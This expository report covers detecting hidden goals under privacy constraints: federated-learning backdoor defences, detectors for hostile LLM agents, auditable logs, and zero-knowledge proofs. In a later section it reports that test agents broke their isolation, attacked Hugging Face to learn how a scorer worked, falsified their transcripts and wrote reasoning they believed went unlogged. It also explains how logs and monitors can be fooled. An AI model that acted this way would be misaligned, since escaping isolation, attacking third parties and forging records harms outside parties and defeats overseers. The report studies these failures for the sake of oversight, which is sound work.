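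The simulation has four pendulums joined by springs, and the attack is on the third. The second pendulum is connected to all the others and looks for the attack, using state estimates that they send with added noise. Wang and colleagues measure privacy by the mutual information between the true states and these noisy messages over five time steps. The results differ according to what the second pendulum's monitor knows about the noise:

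- If the monitor knows the size of the noise, it can adjust the test, and the false-alarm rate stays at the chosen level. More noise reduces both the mutual information and the detection rate.
- If the monitor ignores the noise and keeps using the old test, the false-alarm rate rises. Under a further mathematical condition, it keeps rising as the noise grows.
- If the monitor estimates the size of the combined noise from earlier readings, it can hold the false-alarm rate constant again, but the detection rate still falls as the noise grows.

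The second effect can be calculated for this monitor, which has two measurements and a false-alarm rate that Wang and colleagues set at 25 per cent. If unannounced noise doubles the variance of both values it checks, the rate rises to √0.25, or 50 per cent. For their method to keep the rate below 30 per cent, the noise can raise the variance by only about 15 per cent in any direction. In the earlier example with a single reading, a neighbour that did not know about the added noise would keep its alarm threshold at 1.645 and still catch 73 per cent of attacks, but its false-alarm rate would rise from 5 to 23 per cent.

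A false-alarm rate of 25 per cent is much too high for practical use, because the simulated monitor can run its test 100 times a second and would raise about 25 false alarms every second. The simulation confirms the direction of each effect but provides little evidence of how well a usable detector would perform. Estimating the noise also requires earlier readings known to be free of attacks, and an attacker who was already present would contaminate them.

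If the rival is an eavesdropper, the neighbours could avoid this trade-off by encrypting their messages, or by sharing the random numbers used to generate the noise so that the recipient can subtract it. Wang and colleagues prefer noise because the type of encryption they consider, which allows computation on encrypted data, often requires a lot of communication and computing. Encryption would not help in the model of Katewa and colleagues, because there the neighbours want to hide information from the recipient.

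### Revealing only the total

Suppose three members of a lawful buying group need 4, 7 and 2 tonnes of steel. They want to tell the organiser their total without revealing their individual orders. Each pair agrees on a secret number between 0 and 99. One member adds it to their order and the other subtracts it from theirs. All three then divide their results by 100 and take the remainder.

| Buyer | Order | Secret shared with A | Secret shared with B | Secret shared with C | Number sent |
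|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | | +31 | +58 | 93 |
| B | 7 | −31 | | +12 | 88 |
| C | 2 | −58 | −12 | | 32 |

The numbers sent add up to 213. Dividing by 100 leaves a remainder of 13, which is the correct total. Each number on its own looks completely random to the organiser.

If C falsely orders 60 tonnes, the organiser gets a total of 71. Because the individual orders are masked, the organiser can't tell whether anyone inflated the total, or who did.

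Federated learning, in which many participants train a shared machine-learning model without pooling their data, has the same problem on a larger scale. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server an update, a list of numbers that describes how the model should change. The server combines the updates and returns the new model. Since updates can reveal private training data, participants may use secure aggregation, which lets the server recover only the sum of the updates. But the server then can't inspect a corrupt participant's update, which may damage the model or plant a backdoor that makes it misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger.

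A server that sees individual updates has several defences. *ByzSFL* (2025) describes two of them. Norm bounding limits the size of each update. Krum, for n participants of whom up to f may be corrupt, scores each update by its total squared distance from the n − f − 2 closest updates, so an update far from the rest gets a poor score. Both rules need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

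In principle, participants can run such checks on encrypted data, but this takes a lot of computation. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that many defences sort the updates or choose the next step based on earlier results. A computation on hidden data must not reveal which path it took, so even comparing two numbers has to take as long as the worst case.

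### Privacy, robustness and accuracy

Participants could instead add noise to their updates and send them openly, as the power companies do. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) names the resulting tension between privacy, robustness (resistance to corrupt participants) and utility (roughly the accuracy of the trained model).

A simple case shows how the three conflict. Suppose 100 participants each send one number, honest numbers have a standard deviation of 1, and the server rejects anything more than 3 away from the expected centre. Ten corrupt participants can then shift the average by at most about 0.3. If everyone adds privacy noise with a standard deviation of 2, the honest numbers have a standard deviation of 2.24. The server can respond in two ways:

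- It can widen its limit to 6.7, to reject as few honest numbers as before. The corrupt participants can then shift the average by about 0.67.
- It can keep the limit at 3. It will then reject about 18 per cent of the honest numbers.

In either case, the noise makes the average less accurate even if nobody cheats. More participants would reduce that random error, but not the shift if the corrupt share stayed at 10 per cent.

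Secure aggregation avoids this loss of accuracy because the masks cancel exactly, but the server can't see individual updates and so can't filter them. Each participant must therefore provide some evidence about its update without revealing it.

### Proving that a contribution is within bounds

Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, describe a system in which the server learns only the sum and each participant proves that its update lies within set limits. It works as follows:

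1. Each participant encrypts its update with a new key and sends it to the server. The encryption has the property that the sum of the encrypted updates can be decrypted with the sum of the keys.
2. The participant splits its key into encrypted shares for a committee of other participants. No small group of committee members can reconstruct the key.
3. It attaches proofs that it encrypted the update correctly, that the shares match the key, and that neither the largest entry nor the overall length of the update exceeds the limit.
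4. The server discards updates whose proofs fail. Committee members who find a bad share send the server evidence of it, and the server discards that participant's update as well.
5. Each committee member adds up the shares from the remaining participants. The server uses these totals to reconstruct the sum of the keys and decrypt the sum of the updates.

The proofs reveal nothing else about an update. A later section explains how they work. Corrupt participants can still lie about their updates, but only within the limits. In some earlier systems, the server had to stop as soon as it detected cheating, so a single corrupt participant could block training.

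Ma and colleagues measured the costs on an Apple M4 processor, using one thread for each participant's work and eight for the server's.

| | About 1,000 numbers per update | About 16,000 numbers per update |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a participant to make all proofs | 1.0 s | 14.9 s |
| Share of that time spent on the limits | 0.5 s | 7.9 s |
| Data sent per participant | 166 KB | 660 KB |
| Server time per additional participant | 3 ms | 15 ms |

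This overhead is manageable for small models, but the system isn't meant for large language models. Its main advantage over the closest earlier system, ACORN-robust, is that it needs only 3 rounds of messages. With 1,000 participants, ACORN-robust needs 9 to 13, depending on how many are corrupt. Slow or disconnected participants drop out in every round, and both systems fail if too many do, so a system with more rounds has to wait longer for participants in each. Ma and colleagues report that their system computes a sum up to 8.9 times faster. That figure is partly based on simulation, and they had to estimate ACORN-robust's computing time because its designers had not implemented it.

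The privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol, but allows for it sharing information with some corrupt participants. Corrupt participants can also do harm while staying within the limits on updates. In the tests, each number in an update could be anything from −6 to 6. If 50 of 1,000 participants are corrupt and all send −6 for the same number, they lower its average by 0.3, which would reverse the sign of a change that the honest participants put at 0.1. The limit on overall length would let them do this to more than 7,000 of the 16,000 numbers at once.

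A proof that an update is within bounds therefore doesn't prove that the participant's goal is harmless. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention attacks designed to get past common defences by making only small changes. To catch these attacks, the server needs to know what an update would do to the model, or at least how it compares with other updates.

*SLVR* (2025) describes how to run such checks while the updates remain hidden. Several parties jointly compute the size of each update and compare it with a multiple of the median. They also test how each update changes the model's accuracy on data held by other participants. These checks give the auditor a much better test than a fixed limit, but they require sorting and comparisons, which take a lot of computation on hidden data.

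Lesaignoux and colleagues chose a filter that needs less computation. The server adds up the updates, measures how closely each one's direction matches that of the sum, excludes those below a threshold, and takes a weighted average of the rest. It then publishes proofs that it did this correctly. The proofs do not reveal the updates, or even how many the server excluded, because an attacker could use that information to design an update that just passes. In tests with several kinds of attack, accuracy fell by less than 4 per cent on average, and the proofs took minutes to make and check.

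In this design, however, the server sees every update. The proofs protect the participants from a dishonest server and keep their updates private from each other and from the public. Lesaignoux and colleagues left out privacy from the server because they considered all three problems too much for one paper.

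## Hidden goals among language-model agents

A company that wanted a purchasing agent today would probably build it on a large language model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, describe how such an agent runs. The model plans a step, the software around it turns the plan into an action such as a bid or an email, and the model reads the result and plans again. Much of what determines the agent's goal is therefore ordinary text. An auditor could read it, given access, but different people control different parts:

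| Part of the agent | Example | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the principal | "Pay up to 1,000 dollars" | The company |
| Memory | What other suppliers charged last month | The company |
| Reasoning text | Why the agent turned down an offer of 800 dollars | The company or the model's developer, sometimes only the developer |
| Tools | A supplier database and a payment account | The company |
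| Messages to other agents | An offer of 600 dollars | Both sides |

The company hides the agent's instructions because they contain its price ceiling. The agent's memory may include other people's confidential data. The agent's builder may consider its tools a trade secret, and the model's developer may restrict access to the model's reasoning text because competitors could learn from it.

### Cooperation between closed agents

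The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is one attempt to give agents from different companies a common way to communicate. According to Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, agents can use it to collaborate even when they share no memory, tools or context. The project's documentation, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, describes the agents as "opaque". They can discover each other's capabilities, agree on whether to exchange text, forms or media, and work together on long tasks without exposing their internal state. An agent can therefore know a partner's capabilities without knowing its goals.

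IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists this opacity as a privacy benefit. It protects the purchasing agent's privacy because the seller's agent can complete the negotiation without receiving the instructions that contain the ceiling.

But an auditor who reads only the messages between the agents has no more evidence about the goal than the seller does, because it does not see the instructions, memory or reasoning.

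A company can still log its own agent and show the logs to a competition authority, but the authority would need logs from every company involved, including any with something to hide. The same opacity also keeps the buyer from seeing inside the sellers' agents.

### One hostile agent in a team

*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an observer can find a hidden goal by reading a conversation between agents. The agents worked in teams to answer questions. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini, but one agent in each team had secret instructions to undermine the team while appearing helpful. The observer could read the task and the conversation but not any agent's instructions.

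The hostile agent used one of four strategies. It argued for a defensible but worse answer, presented false claims as established facts, steered the team towards a slightly different question, or dragged out the discussion. Each team had one of three structures. In a centralised team, a coordinator handed out the work and collected the results. In a decentralised team, the agents discussed the question as equals and voted. In a layered team, an agent at the top divided the task, specialists worked on the parts, and another agent checked the result.

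Xie and colleagues built a detector that borrows from personality psychology. It works like this:

1. A language model gives each agent an initial score from 1 to 10 on each of six human personality traits, including honesty, on the basis of its role and early messages.
2. As the conversation continues, the model updates the scores.
3. If an agent's scores have moved by more than 1 point on average, the detector starts to question it, using methods adapted from criminal interrogation. Each question depends on the previous answers.
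4. The model scores the agent again, and the size of the total change decides whether the detector flags it.

For example, if an agent's honesty score falls from 8 to 4 and its conscientiousness score from 7 to 4, while the other four scores stay the same, the average change is 7/6, or about 1.2, which is enough to start the questioning.

The table gives the detection rates on conversations about multiple-choice questions.

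| What the hostile agent did | Layered team | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a worse answer | 78% | 75% | 74% |
| Presented false claims as facts | 68% | 66% | 68% |
| Steered the team to another question | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| Dragged out the discussion | 64% | 60% | 56% |

Between 16 and 25 per cent of the flagged agents were innocent. Xie and colleagues also tested two kinds of hostile agent that made less effort to hide, and the detector caught up to 95 per cent of them in centralised teams.

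The reported percentages are consistent with 80 hostile agents in each condition, so few that the differences between team structures could be chance. For example, the six-trait detector caught 45 of the 80 agents that dragged out discussions in decentralised teams and 51 in layered teams. Versions based on Myers-Briggs and the Big Five, two other personality models, caught 41 and 35 of the 80 in decentralised teams. The six-trait version did best overall in every condition, so its advantage is probably real, though small.

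A larger share of the detector's flags would be wrong if hostile agents were rare. Besides its 45 correct flags, the detector flagged 14 innocent agents. If every team had two honest agents for each hostile one, it flagged about 9 per cent of the honest agents. Among 1,000 purchasing agents of whom 20 fix prices, a detector with the same error rates would flag 11 price-fixers and 86 honest agents, so about seven in eight flags would be wrong.

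On the multiple-choice questions, the most damaging strategies were the easiest to detect. Decentralised teams answered 85 per cent correctly without a hostile agent. Their accuracy fell by 12 percentage points when the hostile agent argued for worse answers, 9 when it made false claims, 6 when it changed the question and 2 when it wasted time. The detection rates in the last column of the table follow the same order. Xie and colleagues call this a trade-off between subtlety and disruption.

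The detection result may not hold for other kinds of task, since Xie and colleagues did not run their detector on programming tasks. On those tasks, changing the question did the most damage in decentralised teams, cutting accuracy from 84 to 51 per cent. With the same strategy, accuracy fell from 56 per cent with three agents to 31 per cent with six.

The detector's task was also easier in one respect because the hostile agents followed fixed instructions and had no reason to plan around it. An agent that knew the test measured changes in apparent personality could try to behave consistently from its first message. Pattanayak and colleagues' radar passed a known test because of the same weakness. However, GPT-4o-mini is a small model by current standards, and a stronger model might be better at both interrogating and lying.

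### What logs leave out

Logs of each agent's actions would give the auditor more to go on than conversation. But Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that most current systems keep records from which nobody could reach a sound verdict. An auditor needs to establish five things:

1. what the agent did,
2. the circumstances in which it did it,
3. whether that broke a rule,
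4. who or what was responsible, and
5. whether anyone has altered the record.

Suppose a market forbids buyers' agents to send their price ceilings to competing buyers. If the log lists every message an agent sent but leaves out the recipients, the auditor can't tell whether the agent obeyed. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a third verdict alongside compliance and violation. They prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field that the rule depends on, the verdict is undecidable however many entries there are. The proof is simple, as they acknowledge, but it means that whoever designs the log has to know first which rules the auditor will check.

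The same action can be innocent or not, depending on the circumstances. In one of their examples, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, or that the agent rewrote it and a person approved the second attempt. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't distinguish a routine email from an attempt to get round the policy.

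Responsibility is harder to trace when several agents are involved. Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third party's software, and that software requests data from an outside service. If the log records only B's request, B appears to have acted alone. In the purchasing example, a low offer might come from the company's instructions, from a subcontracted pricing agent, or from a message that a rival buyer's agent sent an hour earlier.

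Nian and colleagues report that checking each action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds. In experiments where conventional logs were missing, they could still recover part of the information needed to assign responsibility. This partial information may help an investigator decide where to look, but it is a weaker basis for punishing anyone, since the missing part might clear them.

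Their rules are all structural, such as "this tool requires prior approval". An agent can obey every such rule and still pursue a forbidden goal. The price-fixing agent that refuses to go above 600 dollars has used its tools properly and obtained every approval. Even with a complete log of its actions, an auditor would still face the problem described in the earlier sections of inferring a goal from behaviour that fits more than one.

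### Logs in different hands

Even good logs may belong to organisations that will not share them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of common governance, and what an auditor can see changes at each:

- One organisation governs all the agents. An insurer that processes claims with a chain of its own agents can log every step and read it all.
- Several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, as in a shared marketplace. No participant can inspect the others unless the rules allow it, and some have an incentive to resist such rules.
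- Agents meet on the open internet, with no central authority. An agent may not know who operates the other side, and there may be nobody to ask for its logs.

Some failures arise only when several agents interact, and Reid and colleagues emphasise that no single organisation's controls can address them. For example, if sellers' agents fix prices, each seller's logs might show only a series of reasonable-looking price changes, and only someone who could combine the logs would see the pattern. The framework identifies who could act on each risk, and where nobody currently can, but it makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the Australian government to anything.

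An auditor with access to the messages may still not understand them, since language models can pass each other messages that a human reader would not notice. Reid and colleagues consider this kind of hidden coordination, among other failures.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. If the purchasing agent writes "the other buyers agreed to stop at 600", the auditor has evidence that it could not get from the agent's offers. But the reasoning is also model output, like the offers, and may be wrong about why the model acts.

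A model computes each new word from all the text before it, including its own written reasoning, so that reasoning can influence the action that follows. The principal's instructions, earlier messages, and habits acquired in training can also influence the action, even if the reasoning never mentions them. For example, the agent might write a paragraph about the quality of the part and then refuse an offer that it would have refused without writing the paragraph.

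An auditor could test this by changing the reasoning and running the model again, which requires access to the model and not just a stored transcript. If the auditor deletes the sentence about the other buyers and the agent still stops at 600 dollars in 95 out of 100 runs, as it did before, the sentence was probably not needed for the decision. It might still be true, because the model could have picked up the same information from an earlier message. If the agent instead pays 800 dollars in most runs, the sentence mattered.

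Reasoning that looks honest is stronger evidence of honesty when the agent has no reason to think an auditor will read it. If training rewards reasoning that passes inspection, the agent may learn to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what it then does. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that some oversight methods rely on properties of current models that may not last.

### The Hugging Face incident

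Investigators had to use this kind of evidence in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

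*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and unedited reasoning. OpenAI wrote its own report, which METR did not see before publication.

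The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how a scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. But many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had used another route. This motive would have been hard to guess from their actions, because an observer who saw test-takers break into a site that hosts test data would probably conclude that they wanted the answers.

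The agents were also mistaken, since OpenAI ran no such check and they could have submitted their answers and passed. Goal recognition usually assumes that an agent understands its situation, and an observer who assumed this here would have struggled to explain why the agents went to so much trouble. Their written reasoning showed both the goal and the false belief behind it.

METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

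| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model judged that about 60 agents were mainly motivated by the scorer and about 30 by solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. It also thinks the two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's record to learn about the scorer.

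Some agents took risks with their own tasks to get information for the other agents. One had promised on the message board to run a test that would probably ruin its chances, then tried to put it off, and another agent pressed it to keep its word. In its reasoning, the first agent wrote that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to run the test because the information had "high value to many". An observer who had modelled each agent as maximising its own score would have predicted that it would decide not to run the test. METR's account does not confirm that the agent ran it.

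The agents also wrote openly about wrongdoing in their reasoning, often noting that the attack was outside their task. A few limited what they did for ethical reasons. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so.

### What the investigators could not settle

The messages were unencrypted but hard to read. Agents packed requests into long strings of abbreviations, which other agents often understood immediately. METR suggests that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. They therefore had background knowledge that their auditors lacked, even when both had the same text. For example, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project during their first two visits, and learned on the third that it was an agent's name.

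The record was also incomplete. METR estimates that its transcripts covered just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, though METR thinks this was a small share of the total. A large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

More seriously, agents had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained commands whose recorded form or output did not match what had happened. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small and obvious, but it can't rule out others, since a successful forgery would be hard to spot.

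The tamper-evident records that Nian and colleagues recommend would not necessarily solve this. In the stronger versions, each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But if an entry is false when the system writes it, the chain preserves the falsehood. To be useful against a dishonest agent, the logging system has to record actions from somewhere the agent can't interfere with.

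The agents put much less effort into disguising their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to look at it. "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" one of them wrote. METR suggests that this may be related to OpenAI's practice of trying to avoid training on written reasoning, but is not sure. The agents had an incentive to falsify whatever they thought someone would check, so their reasoning might have been much less candid if they had expected the scorer to read it.

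This affects how much weight to give METR's finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. The searches found only weak examples, such as giving a malicious change to Hugging Face's files a harmless-sounding description. OpenAI's researchers told METR that their own unfinished searches for severe deception had found nothing notable. These searches can only find plans that agents wrote down. METR also could not rerun the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The investigators therefore could not change the reasoning to test which of the stated motives had driven the attack.

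They also relied on AI to do most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the agents under investigation. They made mistakes, and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One failed to make clear that the change with the harmless-sounding description was malicious. When METR asked another to review the case, it replied that the first account may have made the behaviour sound too bad, because the agent had obtained approval from the message board, but that approval had come from other agents in the group. METR saw no evidence that the analysts had lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

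METR needed AI analysts to cover this much material in the time available, but relying on them makes the audit less independent. Using a model from another developer and checking a random sample of its work by hand would reduce the risk that the auditor shares the blind spots of the model it is auditing.

### Limiting harm when the goal is unknown

OpenAI and Hugging Face did not need to understand the agents' motives to act against them. On 4 July, before the main message board existed, heavy agent traffic caused an outage at OpenAI. The outage was visible to anyone and led to a security investigation the next day. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out of its systems, which worked whatever the agents wanted. Neither the investigation nor the shutdown prevented the harm. OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July, and the attack was already winding down by the 13th.

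Limits set in advance can reduce losses more than detection does. Suppose 20 of 1,000 purchasing agents have a hidden goal of wasting their principals' money, and each can lose up to 1,000 dollars before anyone notices. The possible loss is 20,000 dollars. A detector that catches 56 per cent of these agents beforehand reduces it to about 9,000. If the companies instead require a person to approve any spending beyond an agent's first 200 dollars, the possible loss falls to 4,000 dollars without a detector. With both, it is about 1,800. However, someone then has to review many honest purchases.

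It is sometimes easier to limit the effects of a hidden goal than to detect the goal. The hostile agents that dragged out discussions were the hardest for Xie and colleagues' detector to catch. They barely affected accuracy, but in decentralised teams they raised the average number of tokens used on a multiple-choice question from about 6,500 to 10,900. A cap on tokens would limit this increase without anyone having to judge the agent's personality. Similarly, a company can test a program before using it and reject it if it solves the wrong problem, whether the cause was a hostile agent or an honest mistake.

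When a detector flags an agent, the response should allow for the detector being wrong. Xie and colleagues compared removing the flagged agent with reminding it of its role and task. Removal raised accuracy by about 10 points in several tests of knowledge and arithmetic but lowered it on programming tasks, perhaps because the team lost a worker. A reminder raised accuracy on the programming tasks by 2 to 4 points. If a detector raises many false alarms, it makes sense to start with a reminder or a temporary limit and remove the agent only if the evidence gets stronger.

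Outcomes can be as ambiguous as messages, though. A low price may reflect a cartel or weak demand, and bidders can coordinate in ways that no test of a single bidder's prices will detect. Checks on outcomes work best when success has a clear standard, such as whether a program passes its tests, and when any harm is small enough to repair afterwards.

Companies also vary in which outcomes they can control. One approach that Reid and colleagues consider for agents on the open internet is to restrict what the agent can do. A company can put a spending limit on its own agent without anyone else's cooperation or logs. But the limit won't protect the company from sellers' agents that have agreed to raise their prices, because each purchase may be overpriced and still fall within the limit.

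## Letting an auditor see what a rival cannot

Observers who read the same record get the same evidence, so a designer who wants to inform the auditor but not the seller has to treat the two differently. The most direct way is to give the auditor better sensors.

### Different sensors

Suppose a truck has to deliver two of four packages, and two of the four are at factory A and two at factory B. There are six possible pairs. A friendly observer and a hostile one both know the possible pairs and watch the truck load. The friendly observer has a database of barcodes that shows which factory a package came from, but not which package it is. The hostile observer can't tell the packages apart at all. If the truck loads both packages from A, the friendly observer knows exactly which pair it is carrying, while the hostile observer still has six possibilities.

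This example comes from *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, by the researchers who devised the k-ambiguous plans described earlier. They score a plan by its goal difference, where n is the number of candidate goals:

goal difference = (goals left to the hostile observer − goals left to the friendly one) / (n − 1)

The truck's plan scores (6 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 1, the highest possible. If the truck took one package from each factory, the friendly observer would be left with four pairs, and the score would fall to (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. The truck can therefore reach the top score only if its customer will accept two packages from the same factory.

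The user sets k and j, and the plan must leave the hostile observer with at least k possible goals and the friendly observer with at most j. If all goals are equally likely and both observers reason perfectly, the hostile observer identifies the true goal with probability at most 1/k, and the friendly observer with probability at least 1/j. As with k-ambiguous plans, a hostile observer who can rerun the planner for each goal may do better than 1/k.

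The measured advantage was small. On three standard planning benchmarks, the average goal difference was 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36. Each problem had five candidate goals, so the hostile observer was left with only about 1.0 to 1.4 more possible goals than the friendly one. The friendly observer had better sensors, which gave some information about which objects the agent had handled, while the hostile observer saw only the type of action. But the search stopped at the first plan that met the user's limits, so better plans may exist. A slower method finds the best plan for a given number of steps, but it could not handle these three benchmarks.

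The method requires the two observers to have different sensors and the agent to know what each can see. A guilty agent could use that knowledge to hide its goal from the auditor, so the method suits partners better than auditors. It could still help an auditor if all honest agents followed plans that rule out the forbidden goal, as suggested earlier.

### A changed environment

A designer who controls the setting can also influence how soon an agent's actions reveal its goal. In goal recognition design, which Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced in 2014, the designer removes some of the agent's available actions so that it has to show its goal earlier, but keeps every goal reachable. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) extends the method to other aims, including keeping goals hidden for longer.

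Their example is the 5-by-5 grid from the earlier sections, where an agent on a shortest route to either top corner can hide its goal for four moves by going straight up. If the designer blocks only the step up from the starting square, the agent has to begin by going left or right. Both corners are still six moves away, but the first move now reveals which one the agent wants.

In the original grid, an agent could give its goal away at once by stepping sideways. A designer who wants privacy can prevent this by blocking four moves, for example every upward move into the top row except the one in the middle column. All shortest routes then go straight up and turn only at the top, so the first four moves are the same for both goals.

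But an agent that wants to hide its goal may take a longer route. Suppose the designer has blocked the step up from the start and the agent will accept two extra moves. It can go left once, up three times, right once and up once. These six moves take it to the middle of the top row, two moves from either corner, and the observer still can't be sure where it is going. The measure that Pozanco and colleagues use can allow for longer routes, but they ran their experiments only on agents that take a shortest route.

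They also found that many environments were hard to improve. They gave their program 15 minutes per task in each of 300 test environments, and it made goals or plans more transparent, or more private, in only about 16 per cent of cases. When it made goals more transparent on grids, the average number of moves an agent could make without revealing its goal fell from 4.2 to 1.8. In some of the other cases, no improvement may have been possible, and in others the program ran out of time.

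Redesigning a system changes the record that both auditors and rivals see. The change favours the auditor only if it makes the forbidden goal distinguishable from lawful ones while keeping the lawful ones hard to tell apart. A market operator might do this by requiring every buyer to open at the same share of the list price and by blocking messages between competing buyers. Opening bids would then reveal nothing about buyers' price ceilings, and a cartel would have to organise outside the market. Lawful buying groups would need an exemption.

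### A restricted question

An auditor can check whether the agent's goal is on a forbidden list without seeing the goal. The agent can provide a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. According to *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026), the European regulation on digital identity wallets already names such proofs as a way to prove facts about a person without disclosing the underlying data. For example, someone could prove that they are over eighteen without giving their date of birth.

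The agent starts with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It hides a number and also stops the agent from changing it later. Suppose every goal has a number. Let G and H be two public points on an elliptic curve, a structure in which anyone can add points together or multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody can feasibly work out what multiple of G equals H. An agent with goal number g picks a random number r and publishes

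C = gG + rH

For every possible goal, some value of r would give the same C, so C reveals nothing about the goal. The agent could later open C as a different goal only if it knew how G and H are related, which is infeasible to compute.

Now let f be the number of a forbidden goal. Anyone can compute

D = C − fG = (g − f)G + rH

If the agent has the forbidden goal, g − f is zero and D is just a multiple of H. Otherwise g − f has an inverse u, a number that gives 1 when multiplied by g − f in the curve's arithmetic. By setting t = −ur, the agent gets

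uD + tH = G

A guilty agent can't find any u and t that satisfy this equation, because its D is a multiple of H, so the equation would tell it what multiple of H equals G. An honest agent therefore only has to show that it knows u and t, without revealing them:

1. The agent picks two random numbers a and b, and sends the auditor A = aD + bH.
2. The auditor replies with a random number e.
3. The agent sends x = a + eu and y = b + et.
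4. The auditor checks that xD + yH = A + eG.

An agent that doesn't know u and t could guess e in advance and prepare a correct reply for that one value. It couldn't prepare correct replies for two values, because two correct replies to the same A would be enough to calculate u and t. Since e comes from an enormous range, the guess is almost certain to be wrong. The auditor learns nothing about u and t because a and b mask them. The auditor could have produced an equally convincing exchange alone, by choosing e, x and y first and calculating A from them.

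The agent repeats the proof for every goal on the list. At the end, the auditor knows only the yes-or-no fact that carried 0.54 bits in the earlier example.

In practice, agents usually replace the auditor's random number with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the earlier messages, so they can send the whole proof at once. Gopalakrishna built a working system of this kind. Its hash includes a one-time code and the identities of both agents and the transaction, so that nobody can reuse an old proof for a new transaction.

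In the main test, a trading agent had to prove that an order was within a $10 million cap without revealing that it was for $7.35 million. The agent committed to the amount, then proved that both the amount and the cap minus the amount lay between zero and a fixed maximum. These proofs are similar to the earlier ones for bounded contributions. A proof for numbers of this size was 608 bytes long and took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 milliseconds to check.

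Common agent protocols, including A2A, had no standard place for such a proof, so Gopalakrishna proposed one and tested it. The method hides the amount, but an observer can still see which checks an agent requests and when. A burst of order-limit checks would suggest that the agent is trading.

### The warhead precedent

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear disarmament. An inspector wants to confirm that an object a country offers for dismantling is a real warhead, but the country must keep the warhead's design secret from the inspector. The two sides have a reference warhead that both accept as real.

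The country sends neutrons through each object to a set of detectors. The counts would normally form an image of the inside, so the country secretly loads each detector with a starting count that cancels the image out. Suppose a real warhead would let 300 neutrons reach one detector. The country loads that detector with 700, so it ends at about 1,000. Every other detector also ends at about 1,000, so the inspector sees a flat image. If a fake lets 450 neutrons reach the same detector, the count ends at about 1,150, which is much too far from 1,000 to be chance.

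The country could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit the fake. To prevent this, it has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. A country that has prepared one set for the fake has an even chance of being caught. If the two sides repeat the test ten times with new detectors, its chance of escaping falls to 1 in 1,024.

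The result shows that the two objects match, but not that the reference warhead was real. The inspector has to establish that in some other way, such as by choosing the warhead at random from missiles in service.

### Proofs about language models

A proof about one committed number is quick because it involves very little arithmetic, but a proof that a language model produced a given output has to cover billions of operations. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, cites about 120 seconds for a model with 7 billion, using a different system. Neither Gopalakrishna nor Zhou ran these proofs, and both models are small by current standards. At 15 minutes each, a purchasing agent that made twenty offers would need five hours of computing to prove that its model produced them.

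Zhou, whose paper comes from a company, proposes a cheaper proof that covers only a comparison of two outputs:

1. The agent, or a trusted replay service, runs the declared model again on the recorded input.
2. It compares the new output with the original, character by character, and divides the number of matching positions by the length of the longer text.
3. It proves to the auditor that the result is above a set threshold, without revealing the input or either output.

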